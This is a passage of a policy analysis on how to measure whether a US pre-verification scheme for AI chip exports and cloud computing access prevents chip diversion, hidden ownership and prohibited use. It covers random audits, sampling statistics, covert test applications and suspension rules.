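The first and last of these have no results because nobody has put them into practice, and the November rule is only weeks old. Only validated status is old enough to have a record. BIS removed three Chinese facilities from the wider program at the end of 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). These removals don't show how often validated companies misuse goods, because a government can also remove a company when its policy toward a country changes.

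### Three harms to count

**Diverted chips** are chips that leave the approved site or never reach it. They are easier to count than contraband because they should stay in one place for years, while a cargo container passes through a port in days. An inspector can compare the seller's record of chips shipped with the operator's record of chips installed. The inspector should then choose serial numbers from the seller's records and ask to see those chips, because an operator that chooses what to show can hide the gaps. If 2 percent of a site's 10,000 chips are missing, a random check of 150 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. Chips could still be moved after a visit, so inspectors would need to return without warning.

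**Hidden owners and end users** are harder to find. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, sold to a customer that was an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on a US restricted list. Checking the customer's name alone would not have matched it to the university. BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know who the customer was. Cadence admitted 61 export violations and faced $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures, according to Miller & Chevalier.

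Cloud providers see company documents, payments and logins, but a front company can make all three look normal. Banks, tax authorities and intelligence agencies may know more about who controls such a company. The number of hidden owners a provider reports depends on how hard it searches, so a better measure is how many an independent investigator finds in a random sample of customers.

**Prohibited use of rented computing power** leaves a good record of how much was used but a poor record of what it was used for. Providers bill by the hour for each chip, so they can calculate each customer's total use. They also know how the chips are connected, which can help distinguish training a model from running one. But Egan and Heim point out that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify in practice. Some providers offer services that make it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's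 data.

A customer can also split its work to stay below a threshold. If the threshold is 10 units and a customer buys 4 units from each of three providers, it uses 12 units while no provider sees more than 4. Egan and Heim compare this with bank customers who broke up cash transactions to avoid the $10,000 reporting limit. Somebody would have to combine the providers' records to notice the splitting. Antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing those records, but the government or a neutral body could combine them.

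### Security measures and service measures

Officials running a scheme can easily report how quickly they approve customers, how many have joined and how many license applications the scheme has made unnecessary. These figures measure service and are worth reporting, since faster approval is a purpose of the scheme, but they can improve while security gets worse. For example, officials who stopped checking who owned each applicant might cut approval time from 60 days to 10.

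Some metrics seem to measure security but only show that somebody carried out a procedure. The number of unverified foreign accounts in the 2024 proposal is one example, because a provider could reduce it to zero by accepting forged documents.

| Type | Measures |
|---|---|
| Service | Approval time; license applications avoided; number of customers enrolled |
| Procedure | Accounts with verified identities; site visits completed; staff trained |
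| Security | Violations in random audits; false applications accepted; chips missing from approved sites |
| Use of freed effort | Staff hours moved to other customers; violations those hours uncovered |

Officials should publish the measures of service and security side by side, so that nobody can present a short approval time as proof that the scheme is safe.

### A baseline and a common definition

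BIS gave no figure for the remote computing at issue when it announced the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Without one, nobody will be able to measure how much the rule reduced it. To reveal any selection effect, a pre-verification scheme should start with random audits of applicants and of similar customers who have not applied, before anyone gets lighter checks.

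Providers could reconstruct some of the baseline from old bills, which show how much computing power each customer used, but they cannot reconstruct ownership if they never asked about it. The November rule may help, because data centers that already provide significant computing power to the companies it covers must obtain a license within 90 days, or by about February 17, 2027. Their applications will give BIS a partial list that leaves out operators that hide what they are doing.

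A baseline audit would delay the launch, and customers would undergo it before receiving anything in return. Customers who have not applied may refuse, so the scheme would need legal authority to audit them. It should also keep auditing both applicants and non-applicants after the launch, because US policy changes too often to rely on a comparison with one earlier year. In March 2026, for example, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

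The scheme also needs one definition of an incident for pre-verified and other customers, unlike CTPAT's incomplete log. A workable definition would be any confirmed case in which:

- a controlled chip was not where its authorization required it to be;
- a restricted party owned, controlled or used an account without permission; or
- a customer used more computing power than its authorization allowed, or used it for a prohibited purpose.

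Officials should count each incident once and record everyone involved, their roles and how the incident came to light. They should list suspected cases separately, counting them as neither violations nor clean records until they are resolved. For example, EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that in November 2026 lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation into suspected chip diversion.

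The figures must also use a fixed definition of ownership. The 2024 proposal would have had providers identify anyone with a 25 percent stake. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, then suspended that change until November 10, 2026. A company 30 percent owned by a listed party would raise a warning under the first test but not the second. If the legal definition changes, officials should also keep publishing figures under the old one, so that readers don't mistake the effect of a new rule for a rise in crime.

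Incidents should be reported as rates, and the choice of denominator can reverse which group has the higher rate. Suppose 300 pre-verified customers have 3 incidents in a year and 2,000 others have 10. The rate per customer is 1 percent for the pre-verified group and 0.5 percent for the rest. But if pre-verified customers used 800 million chip-hours and the others used 200 million, the pre-verified group's rate per chip-hour is about 13 times lower. The rate per customer helps officials decide how many customers to audit, and the rate per chip-hour shows how much computing power is at risk. Officials should publish both, along with the number of audits in each group.

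Recording all this would cost little compared with the audits. The main risk is exposing trade secrets, since a company's chip-hours could reveal when it is training a new model. Publishing only yearly totals for each group would hide most of that timing.

### Random audits of 300 customers

An audit would re-check who owns the customer, compare its chip use with its stated purpose and, if it owns chips, try to locate a sample of them. Auditors should choose customers at random and publish the failure rate for each group. They can still investigate customers they suspect, but should report those results separately.

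Suppose a scheme has 300 pre-verified customers and auditors check 60 of them at random. They find no violations. Assume for now that an audit always detects a violation if there is one. If 14 of the 300 customers were violators, the chance that the sample would miss all of them is:

(240/300) × (239/299) × … × (227/287) = 4.1 percent

The calculation has 14 fractions, one for each violator. With 13 violators, the chance that the audits would find none of them is 5.1 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the clean result rules out 14 or more violators, but there could still be anywhere from zero to 13, or up to 4.3 percent of the customers.

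Real audits will miss some violations, especially hidden owners. The next table shows how many violators could remain after the same 60 clean audits.

| Share of violations an audit detects | Violators still possible | Share of the 300 customers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | 4.3% |
| 80% | 16 | 5.3% |
| 50% | 27 | 9% |
| 25% | 57 | 19% |

An audit that finds only a quarter of violations leaves almost a fifth of the customers under suspicion. Improving the audits may therefore be worth more than doing more of them. The scheme also has to measure how many violations the audits miss. One way is to give auditors test files with hidden violations, without telling them which files are tests, and count how many violations they catch.

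Auditing more customers would also help, but the number needed rises quickly. To show that no more than 3 of the 300 customers are violators, auditors would need clean results from 158 of them, even if the audits caught every violator. Repeating the smaller audit would cost less per year. If the auditors drew a new random sample of 60 the next year and again found no violators, they could rule out more than 6 violators, provided that the same customers were violating the rules in both years.

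It is much harder to show that pre-verified customers break the rules less often than others. If 5 percent of pre-verified customers and 10 percent of the rest broke them, the sample-size formula for cargo examinations would require about 430 audits in each group, which is more than the number of customers in the scheme. A scheme this small could reliably detect only a large difference. If it covered only the few dozen customers with the most computing power, auditors should check all of them every year rather than a sample.

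Audits would be the most expensive part of the plan. According to Data Breach Today, the Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 proposal would affect up to 1,837 providers and resellers and cost them up to $170 million a year, or roughly $93,000 each. If an audit cost $50,000, auditing 60 pre-verified customers and 60 others each year would cost $6 million, less than 4 percent of the $170 million. Audits would also compete with criminal investigations for staff, although BIS has requested enough money for fiscal 2027 to more than double its enforcement team.

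Customers will worry more about exposing their code and data than about the fee. Most of the audit can avoid both by relying on ownership papers, bills and serial numbers, which do not reveal how a model works. But with so little access to code and data, auditors will find few cases of prohibited use by customers whose identity and spending look normal. A scheme should acknowledge that limit by publishing a separate detection rate for each type of harm.

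BIS already requires independent checks that could serve as a partial model. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows case-by-case approval of some AI chips for China if an American laboratory tests each shipment first. The laboratory may test a sample of its choosing and must have no financial interest in the transaction. Those tests confirm how powerful the chips are, but not who uses them after delivery. The rule relies on the buyer's own customer checks and a list of remote users in China and seven other countries to identify those users. Auditors of a pre-verification scheme could be equally independent and check that list against the buyer's accounts.

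### Covert applications and staggered entry

Audits cover only customers the scheme has already accepted, so covert applications are needed to test who can get in. Authorized testers would set up companies with concealed owners or implausible business plans, apply for pre-verified status, and record how many succeed. If the scheme rejected all of 30 such applications, its true acceptance rate for similar ones could still be as high as 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit below 5 percent would take 59 rejections in a row.

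This method suits cloud customers better than data centers. Testers can apply for a cloud account as a fictitious company, but a fictitious data center would have no building to inspect and no host government to vouch for it. They could instead pose as a suspicious tenant and try to rent computing power from an approved data center. This would test the operator's own customer checks, which matter because one approved operator can supply many unvetted users.

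Covert applications do not expose any real customer's data or trade secrets, but they take up reviewers' time, and the testers need legal protection from prosecution for lying on a government form. Senior officials should cancel each test before any chips ship. The bigger weakness is that testers will probably not match a foreign intelligence service, which can buy a real company with years of honest trading. A low acceptance rate is therefore stronger evidence that the scheme can stop ordinary fraud than that it can stop a well-funded state.

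Officials could pick half of the 300 customers by lottery and admit them a year before the rest. Comparing how well each group stops suspicious tenants or keeps track of its chips would help show whether the scheme changes how customers behave.

In a fast-moving industry, a company that waited a year for its chips could lose business to a rival that won the lottery. Officials could reduce this harm by shortening the gap to three months, or by giving the second group the normal checks with a guaranteed decision date. A shorter trial would give them less time to observe a difference, but it is more likely to happen.

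### Suspension rules and access to the data

Officials should decide before the launch which incidents lead to suspension, who decides on it and what a customer must fix to return. The rules should penalize a customer less for a mistake it reports than for one it conceals. If every reported mistake led to automatic suspension, customers would have a strong reason not to report them. BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sales to Huawei, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute, partly because Bosch had reported the sales itself.

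Suspension works better for rented computing power than for chips. Egan and Heim note that a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall a chip after export. Suspending a data center would stop its next shipment but leave it with the chips it already has. The scheme should therefore require more evidence before approving a large chip purchase than before approving a cloud account of the same size.

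Penalties also need to be credible. For more than a decade after 1972, US regulators did not enforce the rule that banks report large cash transactions, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, according to Egan and Heim, but customers also became more evasive. Stricter enforcement of a compute scheme could have both effects in the same year, raising the number of reported incidents and driving some violators elsewhere.

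Independent researchers should be able to study the customer-level records, because officials who run a scheme have an interest in its success. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to keep identification records from third parties unless the law allowed sharing. A new scheme should explicitly allow sharing with evaluators. They could work in a secure government facility, with customers' names replaced by codes, and publish only group totals. Codes would not fully protect the largest customers, since few companies use that much computing power and an insider could guess who they are. The scheme should therefore bar evaluators from working for customers' competitors for some time afterward. A short delay in publication would also make the figures less useful to rivals.

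### Results that should change the scheme

Officials should commit to decision rules before anyone knows the results. The right thresholds depend on how much harm one violation could do, but the 300-customer scheme can illustrate them.

Officials could reasonably expand the scheme after two clean rounds of audits and a long run of rejected covert test applications, provided tests showed that the audits caught most violations. They should also be able to show that they used the time saved to check other customers and that these checks found violations. Even then, they should expand the scheme only to customers similar to those they tested. Good results for American cloud companies would not justify relaxing checks on resellers in countries with a history of diversion.

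Violations do not necessarily mean that the scheme has failed. If auditors found 2 violators among the 60 customers, as many as 28 of the 300 could be violators at 95 percent confidence, again assuming perfect audits. Officials would then check what the cases had in common. If both had hidden owners but all the chips were in place, officials should improve the ownership checks and restore full checks for customers with complicated ownership until new audits find no violations. If both were resellers, officials could remove resellers from the scheme and keep the other customers.

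The lighter checks should end if audits show that pre-verified customers fail the break-even rule by accounting for a larger share of violations than of customers. They should also end if covert applicants keep getting in after officials tighten the vetting, or if officials cannot carry out the evaluation, for example because customers refuse audits. If the lighter checks expired after three years unless the published results met the agreed standard, missing data would count against renewal instead of allowing the scheme to continue by default.

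### Starting before the evidence exists

The best argument for starting early is that the current checks are weak. Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that US cloud providers did not have to verify their customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips. Vetting some customers imperfectly may be better than vetting none. Waiting could also be self-defeating, because a government cannot produce a baseline without knowing who uses large amounts of computing power. Egan and Heim expect a scheme to help officials learn about emerging risks and design more targeted controls. Providers can also shut off access if a cloud customer turns out to be dangerous.

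These are good reasons to start vetting customers and keeping records, but they do not justify reducing the checks. In the first year, pre-verified customers could go through the same transaction checks as everyone else, while officials record which checks they would have skipped. The government would then learn whether skipping those checks would have let violations through.

Companies may not volunteer for vetting that brings them no benefit. Officials could offer them a named contact, a place at the front of the queue and a deadline for each decision. These would save time without removing any checks, although other customers might wait longer unless the government hired more staff.

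The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued that the 2024 proposal did not define its terms well enough and gave too little guidance on what would make a program compliant. It wanted the government to promote industry-vetted programs for deterring abuse before imposing the rule. Pilots of such programs could supply useful evidence if outsiders tested them, but if the industry alone decided which programs were effective, the pilots would have the same weakness as a member survey.

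Starting with lighter checks and promising to evaluate them later is riskier than starting with a year of full checks. CTPAT started with lighter checks in 2001, and customs was still developing outcome measures 25 years later. Once companies have built their business around faster approval, they will resist losing it, and officials will have a successful service to defend. A first year with full checks slows approvals somewhat, but it is the government's only chance to measure what the checks catch before giving them up.
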